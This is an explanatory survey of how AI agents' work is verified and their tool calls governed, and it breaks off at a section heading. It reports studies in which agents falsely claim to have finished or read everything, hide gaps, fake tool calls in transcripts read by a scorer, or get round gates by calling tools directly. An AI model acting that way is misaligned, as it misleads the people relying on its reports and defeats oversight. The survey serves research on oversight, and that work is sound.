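# Systems that verify AI agents' work and govern their actions: what has been built and what is missing

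## What it means to verify an agent's work and to govern its actions

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling software tools. A person gives it an assignment in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug or handling a refund, and the agent reads files, runs programs, changes records or sends messages until it stops and reports back. People who rely on that work need to know whether the work and the report are right, and they need some control over what the agent does along the way. Researchers and companies have built many systems for each purpose, and some do a little of both.

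### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how a run proceeds inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, combines the user's instruction with other text into a prompt. The model then produces either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a request to do something outside the model, such as run a command. The harness runs the tool call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. One turn can contain hundreds of these rounds.

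Bolin notes that such an agent's main output is often the code it changes on the user's machine. The agent also writes a closing message, and his example is "I added the architecture.md you asked for". The loop as he describes it has no step that compares this message with the files.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) calls the full sequence of an agent's steps the execution path. Each step has a type (a model call, a tool call or a delegation to another agent), an input and an output. The path is not fixed in advance, and two runs of the same agent on the same task can take different paths.

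Suppose a law firm asks an agent to review ten contracts and email a summary to a client. The agent opens seven, writes and sends the summary, and adds that it reviewed all ten. Someone could check the agent's actions (opening the files and sending the email), its output (the summary), or its claim about the work (that it reviewed all ten). The agent had permission to open the files and write to the client, and the summary may describe the seven contracts accurately, but the claim that it reviewed all ten is false.

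Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case with real agents in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave agents five file-review jobs and used the tool calls to compute which files had reached the model, counting a file as read if even one distinctive line from it got through. Agents still missed at least one file in about two thirds of runs. The paper sorts these incomplete reviews into admissions, where the agent discloses the gap, omissions, where it doesn't mention the gap, and overclaims, where it states that it read everything, as in the ten-contract email.

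That sorting does not depend on the quality of the review. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) likewise separates how well an agent did a task from how accurately it reported the work. An agent can report an unfinished task accurately, or finish a task well and describe it wrongly, so testing the output does not check the agent's claims about it.

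### Verifying and governing

Verifying an agent's work means finding out whether something about it is true, such as whether the tests pass, the summary matches the contracts, or the agent opened ten files. Governing its actions means deciding what may happen, such as which tool calls run, which files are off limits, and whether the email goes out. The technical vocabulary blurs this distinction. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that papers use "runtime monitoring" both for software that reports a violation and for software that stops one.

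An agent can take only permitted actions and still produce wrong work. In a case that Yang and colleagues took from real developer conversations, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to create the tables and wrote that they would now exist before other parts of the program used them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent's routine had discarded every chunk of SQL, the language of database commands, because each chunk began with a comment. This is a false success, in which the agent reports that a task is complete but the state of the system shows that it is not. Access rules would not have prevented it, because the user had asked for this kind of edit.

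Correct work can also come from a forbidden action. For example, an airline's agent might refund the right amount to the right customer but skip the authorization that the airline's rules require. A benchmark that checks only the final state of the database would count this as a full success. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call it a corrupt success. They re-examined the successes of three models on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, and found violations in 27 to 78% of them. That range needs some care, because the violations include ignoring a customer's stated preference or leaving a question unanswered, and because GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the three models tested. But the basic observation, that a correct end state can hide a broken rule, does not depend on the exact figure.

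A check before each action can't catch bad results as well, because the results don't exist yet. Kaptein and colleagues write a policy as a function π(A, P, s\*, Σ), which returns the probability that the next action breaks the policy. Its inputs are the agent A, the path so far P, the proposed action s\*, and a store Σ of relevant facts about all the organization's agents, but not the result of s\*. The path is very useful because the risk of an action can depend on earlier ones. A database read is harmless on its own, but an external email after a read of confidential data may be a leak. In the ten-contract case, a rule could hold the email until the harness has verified that the path contains reads of all ten files.

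An action gate is a check that runs before a tool call and can stop it. A completion gate is a check that must pass before work counts as finished. Either gate is fail-closed if it blocks the action or withholds approval when the check itself breaks or cannot run.

Stopping an agent's bad actions does not ensure that it does good work. In one τ-bench study that Dantas and colleagues review, blocking 94% of unsafe actions still meant that, in most settings, agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

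### Three older ideas

Computer security had versions of these problems long before language models. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, always run, and be small enough to analyze and test completely. Anderson showed that a commercial operating system of the time failed because most of it ran with the memory check suspended, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too big to serve as the monitor itself. An action gate is an attempt at a reference monitor for agents, and making it always run is still hard. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers only the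 shell tool that Codex supplies, and tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

Businesses tend to worry more about fraud and error than about secrecy. *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (Clark and Wilson, 1987) borrows the principle of separation of duty from bookkeeping. One employee authorizes a purchase, another records the delivery, and another approves the payment, so that no single person can pay for goods that never arrived. The paper's basic rule for computers is that anyone allowed to create or certify a transaction procedure may not run it on live data. The protection fails if the employees collude. If the duties are divided between two copies of one language model, it can fail without collusion, because both copies may make the same mistake.

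*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes how a computer can safely run a program from a source it doesn't trust. The receiver publishes a safety policy, and the producer supplies the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The receiver runs a small proof checker before executing the program. If someone alters the program or the proof, either the check fails or the altered program is still safe. The proof guarantees only what the policy requires. In Necula's main example, a function that adds up the numbers in a list must read only valid memory and return an integer, so a function that returned the wrong integer could also pass.

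### Who may declare the work finished

In Necula's scheme, the untrusted producer supplies the proof. This does no harm, because the receiver doesn't trust the producer's claim until its own checker accepts the proof. Agent systems often lack an equivalent safeguard. In self-certification, the agent that did the work also declares it correct or complete, and the harness or the recipient accepts that declaration.

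It is useful for an agent to test its own work. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) counts it as verification when an agent runs tests on a finished candidate or queries the service it has set up, but not when it only remarks that the result looks correct or calls the command that ends the task. *Bounded Loops* (2026) lets a worker assert that it is finished, but a separate gate returns the verdict.

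Self-certification refusal means that a system does not accept an agent's work on the agent's word alone. It is absent if the agent's closing message decides whether the work is accepted, advised if there is a separate check but someone can ignore it, and enforced if the agent cannot issue the approval itself.

Asking a model to review its own work is a weak substitute for verification. In an experiment in *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026), a model called Phi reviewed its own plan and listed exactly what it had to establish. When it then closed the task directly, it accepted its own unsupported claim of completion. According to the paper, a real verifier needs evidence requirements that nobody can change midway, access to outside proof, a permanent record of failed attempts and the authority to keep the task open. The verifier may itself be a model.

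Other designs add further conditions:

- In *Bounded Loops*, the worker cannot write the gate's code and the gate does not read the worker's transcript, because a worker that describes its work persuasively would be "talking directly to its own judge". This independence is structural, with no promise that worker and gate make different errors.
- *Task-State Governance* (2026), which concerns agents that operate screens, has a separate verifier look at fresh screenshots. It demands visible evidence that the agent made the change, since the screen may have looked right from the start, and it checks that protected fields still show the same values.
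- *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) keeps the verifier's tests hidden from the agent that builds the software, and forbids the verifier to repair what it finds. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) gives a reason for the ban on repairs: if a verifier quietly fixes a patch and then passes it, the log no longer separates checking from repair.

The ten-contract case shows a problem with the rule against transcripts. Reading a file doesn't change it, and a fluent summary may not show which contracts the agent skipped. A gate that checks only the finished work can miss them, because the evidence is in the record of tool calls. Smyth and colleagues found a workable compromise. Ordinary software computes from the tool calls which files reached the model. A judge model, meaning a language model that assesses another model's action or output, receives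 that list and the delivered work, but never the transcript, which contains the agent's running commentary.

### What the recipient learns

Coverage disclosure means telling the recipient what was checked and what was not. A system may provide no disclosure, have the agent write it, or have software compute it from records. The agent's version can be accurate, but the same agent also wrote the false claim "all ten reviewed".

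*Who Verifies the Builder?* lists "no self-certification" and the reporting of what was not verified as separate principles, and a system can satisfy one without the other. Suppose the law firm installs a completion gate that the agent cannot influence, and the gate checks that the summary names the right client and has a section for every contract. The gate can refuse a summary that fails these checks, but when a summary passes, the client sees the word "approved" without learning that nobody compared the sections with the contracts. Suppose instead that there is no gate, the agent approves its own work, and the harness attaches a list of the seven files the agent opened and the three it did not. Many clients would find this more useful than the gate's approval, although nothing stops the agent from sending poor work.

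A checker should sometimes abstain, which means reporting that the evidence does not allow a verdict. Yang and colleagues classified 395 disputed claims by coding agents and left 56 unresolved because the records did not establish the state of the work. In their separate sample of ordinary reports, a missing test was not enough on its own to mark a claim as unfaithful. If the law firm's harness had lost its log for three of the contracts, "reviewed" and "not reviewed" would both be guesses. Somebody would then have to decide what happens to the email, and a fail-closed gate would hold it.

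### Questions for comparing systems

Five questions separate most of the systems in this field.

| Question | Possible answers | In the ten-contract case |
|---|---|---|
| What does the system check? | An action, a finished output or a claim about the work | The email, the summary or "all ten reviewed" |
| When does it check? | Before an action, before completion or afterwards | Before the email leaves, or once the client has it |
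| Who does the checking? | The agent, ordinary software, a judge model or a person | A script that counts opened files, or a lawyer |
| What follows a failure? | A record, advice or a block | A log entry, a warning to the firm or no email |
| What does the recipient learn? | Nothing, the agent's own account or an account computed from records | Silence, "I skipped three" or a list of unopened files |

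The fourth question is how strongly a system enforces its checks. When a check fails, the system can simply record the failure, advise someone who is free to carry on, or block the action or the approval. Some systems also issue a receipt, a signed record of an action or a verdict that someone else can check later.

The timing of a check limits what it can examine and what it can prevent. Of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues classified, 15 involve checks before execution starts, 8 during it and 6 afterwards; the rest have no defined time for checking. Most of the early checks need a finite workflow specified in advance, which an open-ended agent does not have. Late checks can use the whole record, but they cannot prevent an action that has already happened, such as sending an email to a client.

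The choice of checker matters just as much. A script that counts opened files takes little compute and can run before the agent sends the email, but it shows only that some text from each contract reached the model. A person or another model must compare the summary with the contracts to determine whether it describes the termination clauses correctly.

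## How often agents report work they did not do

Four studies from 2026 measured how often agents misreport their work in file reviews, simulated customer-service and app tasks, real programming sessions, and robot control. Each compares the agent's account with other evidence of what happened. The rates range from 3% to more than 80%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what each study counts and the denominator it uses.

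### False claims and undisclosed gaps

In the ten-contract case, "all ten reviewed" was a false claim. If the agent had instead sent the summary without mentioning the three contracts it skipped, it would have left an undisclosed gap, and every sentence might have been true. The client would probably believe the same wrong thing either way. A checker can test a false claim against the log, but an undisclosed gap gives it no statement to test, so it has to start from the assignment and work out what is missing.

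Smyth and colleagues counted the two separately. They ran each of twelve models on five file reviews, usually 20 times per review, for 1,140 runs in all. The reviews ranged from a security audit of 100 files to a planning brief based on 519 documents. Every collection fitted in the context window of every proprietary model. The prompt asked the agent to say how it had scoped its review, which gave it an obvious place to admit a shortfall.

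Agents missed at least one file in 774 reviews (67.9%). In 52.8% of these they falsely claimed full coverage, in 27.5% they did not disclose the gap, and in 19.6% they admitted it. The paper calls the first two groups "misleading". Together they made up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, with rates for individual models between 59% and 96%.

Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 mathematical proofs and reported that it had read them all in full. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments service. This was true but misleading, because compiling a file does not show its contents to the model, and the agent had never opened 85 of them. Claude Opus 5 read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and honestly reported a group of 113 unread ones as the main gap in its review.

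Grok-4.6 made false claims in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs, the lowest rate of the twelve models, but failed to disclose the unfinished work in another 65.9%. Claude Opus 5 made false claims in 59% of its incomplete runs and had none of the second kind. A test that counted only false claims would rank Grok far ahead of Claude, even though Grok misled the user more often.

The combined figure is also more reliable than the split between reports that claimed full coverage and reports that just failed to mention the gap. A judge model sorted the incomplete runs, and when the researchers repeated its verdicts eight times, 91% were unanimous. Most of the disagreements were about which of those two groups a report belonged in.

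Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Agents that touched every file missed 32% of the defects, agents with undisclosed gaps missed 42%, and agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58%. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 77%, but a user would at least know not to rely on their reviews.

These rates are for demanding tasks. The researchers developed the tasks by testing them on Claude Opus, and they made the collections large partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior.

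### Success claims that the system's state contradicts

Success is easier to check in customer service than in a file review, because the database shows whether a refund was made. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analyzed 9,876 recorded runs from eight model families on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, which determines whether each run succeeded from its final state. Advani used text patterns to classify the agents' closing messages in the 1,730 failed runs, and a hand check of 200 agreed with 91.5% of the labels. The agent falsely claimed success in 35.6% of failures and acknowledged the failure or handed the case over in 43.5%. The rest were ambiguous.

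False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 48% in retail (the paper's introduction gives the range as 44 to 52%), but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can also check the state of the system. The share also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The Qwen model tended to reason at length that the action should have worked, without checking that it had.

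Advani's highest figure comes from AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps for email, shopping, payments and music. Agents write "success" or "fail" into a database field, so nobody has to interpret their wording. In 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with an entry, the agent had written "success". This figure should be read with great caution because the models date from the GPT-4o era and the sample is selective. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they wrote "success" whenever they finished, and also excluded runs that stopped without an entry. In a typical false success, the agent read data repeatedly, changed nothing and declared the task complete.

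Judge models were poor at spotting these false successes. Advani gave five judges, all from 2024 or 2025, the records of a sample of 295 τ²-bench runs and asked them whether the agent had completed each task. Advani scored the judges by AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspect than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65 with any prompt, even when given the benchmark's own task specification.

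The main reason seems to be that the judges took confident language as evidence. They read "Your refund has been processed" as success and "I'm unable to apply that" as failure, whatever the database contained. When they had to separate false successes from honest failures, they scored 0.18 to 0.30, much worse than guessing. But wording can't be the whole explanation, because removing everything the agent wrote raised the best score only to 0.605. On AppWorld the judges saw only a list of calls to the apps, and they tended to treat a long list as a sign of finished work. GPT-4o scored 0.537 there when told that a run which only reads data cannot complete a task that requires a change.

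A simple classifier trained on word frequencies scored 0.83 on τ²-bench tasks it had not seen. When it flagged 10% of runs for human review, it caught 72% of false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, but half of its flags were false alarms. It lost much of its accuracy when Advani moved it between airline and retail tasks, because it had learned the wording typical of false successes in one setting. It can help select runs for review, but it does not check the database to confirm that the work was done.

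### Reports from real programming work

Yang and colleagues studied how often this happens in developers' own work, which benchmarks do not measure. They sampled 435 reports from recorded sessions with coding agents and compared each with the conversation and tool records that preceded it. In 162 reports (37.2%), they found at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence, and 100 of those reports contained more than one.

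To see what kinds of claim go wrong, they used a separate collection of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were inaccurate or unsupported. A few claims fall into more than one category:

- Overstated task success accounts for 235 claims (69.3%). The agent announces that something is complete or works when the records do not establish it.
- Misreported observations account for 45 (13.3%). One agent reported 14 pending to-do items when the directory held ten.
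- Faulty technical explanations account for 42 (12.4%). An agent blamed one audio function for a silent player, although its tests had not isolated the cause.
- Misattributed evidence accounts for 28 (8.3%). An agent called a new fix "deployed and healthy" on the strength of a health check that covered the previous version.

In one case, an agent did substantial work before falsely reporting that it had finished. A developer wanted it to update a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes awaiting review. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a branch and reported "Done". The user then noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried pushing to the branch name it expected, but nothing changed. It then found that the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy of the project, while it had been pushing to the main repository.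 It pushed the merge to the contributor's copy and confirmed that the pull request now pointed to the merge and had no conflicts.

The tests had passed and the push had succeeded, so a gate that checked only those results would have approved the work. It also needed to check whether the changes had reached the place the user named. In the disputed cases, resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded activity, though the median time was under six minutes.

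This study also suggests that the weakness of Advani's judges can be overcome. A detector built on GPT-6 Astra extracted each claim and compared it with the records. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. With a one-line request instead, the same model found 60%. The researchers caution that their annotations and the detector may share errors. The sample is also limited because it comes from developers who chose to publish their logs, and abandoned sessions may have left no logs.

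### Robots that stop too early

*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra on 30 simulated robot tasks, such as setting a table or lining up dominoes. The agent has to decide when it is finished, and a separate scorer determines success from the recorded movements of the objects. Claude Code claimed completion at the end of 82.1% of its failed episodes, and Codex did so in 70.9% of its own.

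The agents had often already received evidence that they had failed. In one domino episode, Codex noted that a blue domino had fallen during handling, then declared the task done anyway. Bai and colleagues gave a fresh copy of GPT-6 Astra the task instructions and the last images that the agent had received. On 23 of the tasks, this judge recognized 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's, while accepting more than 95% of each agent's true completions. Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims without looking at the scene again, and Codex made 92.1% of its false claims that way.

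The choice of the 23 tasks favored such a judge. The researchers dropped six tasks whose outcome is hard to see in a final image, such as playing a tune, and one that neither agent completed.

### Why the rates cannot be averaged

The rate of false claims can depend heavily on the denominator. In the robot study, the same false claims by Claude Code make up 82% of its failed episodes, 26% of its completion claims and about 25% of all its episodes. The last column of the table is calculated from the counts and percentages the studies report.

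| Study | Published rate | Out of | Share of all runs or reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | 80.4% misleading | Incomplete reviews | 54.6% |
| Advani, τ²-bench | 35.6% false success | Failed runs | 6.2% |
| Advani, AppWorld | 75.8% false success | Failed runs with a stated outcome, from two agent designs | No comparable figure |
| Yang and colleagues | 37.2% with an unfaithful claim | All sampled reports | 37.2% |
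| Bai and colleagues, Claude Code | 82.1% false completion claim | Failed episodes | About 25% |
| Bai and colleagues, Codex | 70.9% false completion claim | Failed episodes | About 20% |

Even the figures in the last column can't be meaningfully averaged. An agent that did not complete a review may still have found everything important in the files it opened. The coding reports contain nearly six checkable claims each, and one wrong count is enough to put a report in the 37%. The researchers also chose tasks in different ways, from designing laborious reviews to using whatever developers happened to be doing.

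The share of failures that mislead users can rise while users are misled less often. In a further experiment, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade six of the models to divide the reading among subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts. When subagents were required, incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, but the number of misleading reports fell from about 276 to 183 because far fewer reviews were incomplete. For someone choosing a setup for a law firm, the drop in the number of misleading reports matters more than the rise in their share.

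### What the studies say about intent

None of the four studies establishes that an agent meant to deceive anyone. They compare a report with a record, and a mismatch can have many causes.

Poorly worded tool output is one cause of false reports. In *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), it led agents to overclaim in 62 to 100% of answers, depending on the type of error. Clear wording cut false statements about a search's scope to 8%, about its completeness to zero and about uncertainty to 20%. A fourth type of error remained in 94% of answers even with clear wording. In these cases, the user wanted a scan ID but the tool had returned only a document ID.

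Agents also understate their progress. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had agents on τ²-bench label each message with the task's current stage, and compared the labels with the system's state. Some models did badly in the middle of a task, but most of their wrong labels named a stage they had already passed, and only 10 to 18% declared completion prematurely. Three newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, were much better mid-task but correctly labeled finished work only 48 to 64% of the time, and every error there understated their progress. A tendency to overstate success would not explain these errors, though some may come from agents waiting for the customer to confirm that the problem was solved.

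Other cases are harder to excuse as ignorance. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to email a handbook to a new employee. The agent noted in its reasoning that it would not be able to attach the file, but two steps later it sent an email saying the handbook was attached. In another case, an agent clicked "Pay" on a flight-booking page, skipped the snapshot that would have shown the result, and reported seeing a message that payment was complete. The page still showed the payment form. The agent then created two calendar events for the flights and told the user the booking was done. The paper gives no rate for such cases, and the transcripts cannot show whether the agents were concealing failures or had lost track of them.

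Smyth and colleagues suggest that training is the underlying cause. Graders may reward a report that looks complete because they cannot tell whether the work was done. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did what they reported, so they never learned to distinguish doing the work from claiming it. The researchers did not test either explanation, and neither requires that agents plan to deceive.

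The design of checks depends on whether an agent means to deceive, because an agent that merely loses track of its work will leave an accurate log. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, into agents that expected a scorer to read their transcripts. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. A check that relies on the log is safe against such agents only if they cannot write to the log.

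### Evidence for independent checking

Advani treats it as a hypothesis that independent checking explains the gap between telecom and the other τ²-bench domains. Telecom is the only domain of this kind, it has only 15 false successes, and its tasks differ from airline and retail tasks in other ways. For example, Advani's text patterns classify a transfer to a human as an honest failure, and Wang and colleagues note that 20 of the telecom tasks require one. Some of the gap may therefore come from how telecom conversations end.

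The robot judge is a better comparison. For Codex, the judge was the same underlying model as the agent and saw only images the agent already had, so neither a stronger model nor extra evidence explains why it caught four fifths of the false claims. But the judge had both a fresh context and a single question to answer, while the agent was also running the robot, and the comparison can't separate these two effects. The judging also took place after the episodes were over, so it doesn't show how many failures the agent would have repaired if the judge had rejected its claim.

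Bai and colleagues tested a check after each grasp or placement. Without it, the agent claimed completion in 87.5% of failed episodes. Reporting failed actions to the agent lowered that share to 81.2%, but with 60 episodes per condition, the difference was one episode. Adding automatic retries lowered the share to 75%, but more episodes failed, so the number of false claims rose by one. Checks on single actions can miss a failure of the whole task, because an agent can place every domino successfully and still leave a gap in the row.

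The subagent experiment compared two ways of dividing the reading among agents on the same tasks, but no independent checker reviewed the final report. Wang and colleagues found that different rules for ending a run led to different task outcomes, which is a reason to expect that a completion gate would matter. Measuring its effect would require an experiment that none of the four measurements includes: running the same agents on the same tasks with and without the gate, and counting the false reports that reach the recipient.

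## Rules that check an action before it runs

An action gate checks each of an agent's tool calls against written rules before the call runs. Some gates enforce their rules almost perfectly. It is harder to write rules that express what people intended, and to get useful work out of an agent after the gate refuses an action.

### How a gate handles one tool call

Suppose the agent in the ten-contract case has written its summary and now requests a call to the email tool, with an address, a subject line and a text. A gate handles the request in five steps:

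1. The harness intercepts the call before the email tool receives it.
2. The gate collects context, such as which agent is calling, which client the work is for and what the agent has done so far.
3. The gate evaluates its rules against the call and the context.
4. It returns a verdict, such as allow, refuse or ask a person.
5. The harness applies the verdict by running the call, sending the agent an error message or waiting for the person's answer.

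Here is one rule for the law firm, in the notation of a system called AgentSpec:

```
rule @only_email_the_client
trigger SendEmail
check
  !recipient_is_client
enforce
  stop
end
```

The name `recipient_is_client` stands for a short program that compares the address with the firm's client record, and the exclamation mark means "not". If the address doesn't match, the gate ends the run before the email is sent. If it matches, the email goes out whether or not its text, such as "I reviewed all ten contracts", is true. The firm could add a rule that searches for "all ten" and compares the claim with the log of opened files, but someone would have to foresee that wording.

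A gate, like a reference monitor, can check only the calls that pass through it. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an agent that can run code could write a program that calls a tool directly. They therefore describe complete interception as "an architectural assumption, not a proven invariant". They also distinguish enforced compliance from voluntary compliance, in which the agent is responsible for calling the gate and may skip the call.

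A gate also needs a rule for cases where its check is inconclusive. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a verifier for actions such as shell commands. For a command that uses the search program `grep`, the verifier confirms that `grep` is installed and accepts each option, and that the command parses. If the evidence is ambiguous, the verifier may "abstain", which here means letting the action through, perhaps with a warning. The paper scores a verifier on the share of all actions that are both admitted and correct, and on the share of admitted actions that do not fail silently. It uses both measures because a verifier that refuses everything is "trivially safe but useless". Letting doubtful actions through makes sense for a search command, but a law firm would probably want to block a doubtful email that it could not recall.

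### AgentSpec

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) defines a small language in which every rule has three working parts: a trigger, predicates and an enforcement. The trigger is an event, such as a tool call, a change in the environment or the agent finishing its task. The predicates are yes-or-no tests, written as ordinary program functions, and the rule applies only when all of them are true. The enforcement then stops the run, asks the user, carries out a prepared action, or tells the model about the violation and has it choose again.

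In the leading example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but the user may also know other people called Bob. When the agent tries to use the transfer tool, the rule checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, prompts the user to confirm.

AgentSpec runs inside LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents. It interrupts the agent loop before an action, after a result comes back and when the agent finishes. A completion gate could also run at that last point, although the paper's example rules all concern actions or changes in the environment.

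The researchers first tested AgentSpec on a coding agent that received 750 risky instructions, using rules they wrote from the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks. The agent refused many of the instructions but tried to run code in 422 cases, and AgentSpec flagged 333 of them. It flagged nothing in two of the 25 risk categories because the agent's code did not contain the fault in question. Without those two categories, the rate is 91%, which fits the paper's headline of "over 90%". The researchers then acted as the user and let 58 of the flagged programs run because they judged them harmless. By their judgment, about one flag in six was a false alarm.

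In tests with simulated household robots, AgentSpec stopped every hazardous task in ten categories. Without it, the robot carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. One rule, which stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything that is not on a list of objects that may get wet, covered 96 of the 250 hazards. With AgentSpec, the robot completed 54.26% of safe tasks, down from 58.62%. In eight driving scenarios, the rules prevented every traffic violation.

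Evaluating the predicates took under three milliseconds, while the coding agent's average run took 25 seconds. Rules of this kind therefore add little delay, unless enforcement waits for a person or calls another model.

### Agent-C

Many workplace rules concern the order of events, such as checking a customer's identity before opening the account. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system called Agent-C for such rules. Its most useful building block is Before(P, φ₁, Q, φ₂), which the paper defines in logic roughly as follows:

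for every time t, if the agent calls P at t and φ₁ holds, then there is an earlier time t′ < t at which the agent called Q and φ₂ held.

In τ-bench's online shop, P is the call that reads an order and Q is the call that looks up a customer by email address. The condition φ₂ requires that the lookup succeeded, that the order exists and that it belongs to that customer. Since the conversation might not show who owns an order, Agent-C lets rules query the shop's database through read-only functions.

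The law firm's rule that holds the email until the agent has opened every file would take ten such formulas, one for each contract. In each formula, P is sending the email and Q is opening that contract's file.

Agent-C checks a tool call while the model is still generating it. Once the model has produced the tool's name and arguments, Agent-C fetches any database facts the rules depend on. It then adds the proposed call to the record of the run so far and translates the record and the rules into one logical formula. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, checks whether the run could continue in a way that satisfies every rule. If it could, the call may run. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call, returns the model to the point where it chose the tool and has it generate again. After a fixed number of failures, the agent receives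 an error message instead.

A call runs only if the solver returns a positive result. The gate fails closed on timeouts, blocking the call if the solver has no answer after two minutes.

Rewinding requires the model's probabilities for each next word, which companies with closed models do not provide. For those models, Agent-C discards the whole call and prompts the model again. In tests of both methods on the open model Qwen3-8B, neither method allowed any rule violations, but rewinding used up to 40% fewer input tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes) and completed three to six percentage points more of the tasks.

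Putting a rule in the prompt does not guarantee that an agent will follow it. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account, which the shop's policy prohibits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the policy in its instructions but tried to make the refund anyway. With Agent-C, it refused and passed the case to a human. Sonnet with Agent-C obeyed the rules in all 17 adversarial shop tasks like this one. Without Agent-C, it obeyed them in four and carried out the harmful request in five.

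Agent-C reached 100% compliance with every model in both domains, which its design largely guarantees. Kamath and colleagues prove that if a run has complied so far and Agent-C releases another call, the run still complies with that call included. The proof covers the formal rules but can't show that they accurately express the shop's written policy.

### Policies on Paths

Agent-C's record covers a single agent, but some violations involve two. *Policies on Paths*, by Kaptein and colleagues, describes a bank with an advisory agent and a trading agent that must not share certain information. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to the trading agent. Each agent stays within its own permissions, but the delegation breaches the information barrier between them. A rule can catch this only if the gate keeps a shared record of what every agent has accessed. In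 the paper's policy function, the store Σ holds this record.

Their policies return probabilities, where AgentSpec and Agent-C give a yes or no. A policy against data leaks, for instance, gives an external email a score equal to the highest sensitivity level the agent has touched, divided by the maximum level. The gate then combines the scores π₁, π₂ and so on into the probability that the action breaks at least one policy:

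v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…

If one policy returns 0.5 and another 0.2, the combined score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. This formula is correct only if the violations are independent, and violations of two policies about the same email rarely would be. The problem doesn't arise when policies return only 0 or 1, as Kaptein and colleagues expect most to do.

An organization then sets a risk budget B and tries to get as much useful work as possible from its agents while keeping the expected number of violations below B. The goal has to include useful work because otherwise the best gate would block every task.

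In this framework, ordinary access control is a policy that depends only on the agent's identity and the type of action. It can block all email, but it can't block email only when the agent has already read confidential data. An instruction in the prompt does not count as a policy, because nothing stops the action if the model ignores it.

A gate can keep a short summary of the history instead of rereading all of it at every step. The summary might include the highest sensitivity level so far, whether a person has given approval and how many steps the agent has taken. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. It doesn't explain how an organization would arrive at trustworthy values such as 0.2 or 0.5.

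### AgenticRei

Permission to do something often comes with a duty. For example, an employee who reads a regulated dataset may have to log the access within 60 seconds. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* that common policy languages can decide whether to allow an action but have no built-in way to express what must be done afterwards. Their system, AgenticRei, handles permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations, which release an agent from an obligation.

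AgenticRei reduces each intercepted call to who is acting, what the action is and what it affects. A logic engine outside the model then returns "permit", "prohibit" or "default-deny". It returns "default-deny" if no rule permits the action or if a timeout or internal error occurs, so this gate is fail-closed as well.

In the paper's main example of an obligation, an agent may install software on a company machine but must then notify the head of information security. AgenticRei allows the installation and adds the obligation to the text the agent receives as the tool's result. It also registers a deadline and raises an alert if the deadline passes.

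Two other features address problems in large organizations. When rules conflict, a further rule determines which one takes priority. For example, a permission for agents with a credential from the company's compliance office can override a ban on exporting regulated data, and the policy specifies which office's credentials count. Rules can also cover whole classes of things. A ban on reading protected health information applies to a child's cancer records without naming them, as long as someone has classified them as health records.

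Joshi and colleagues' prototype returns a decision in under ten milliseconds. They demonstrate it on example policies but do not measure how agents behave under it. The prototype only simulates credential checks, and they are still connecting it to the software that companies use to run agents. Commercial gates from Microsoft and Cisco also check actions at execution time.

### What a monitor that can only halt cannot enforce

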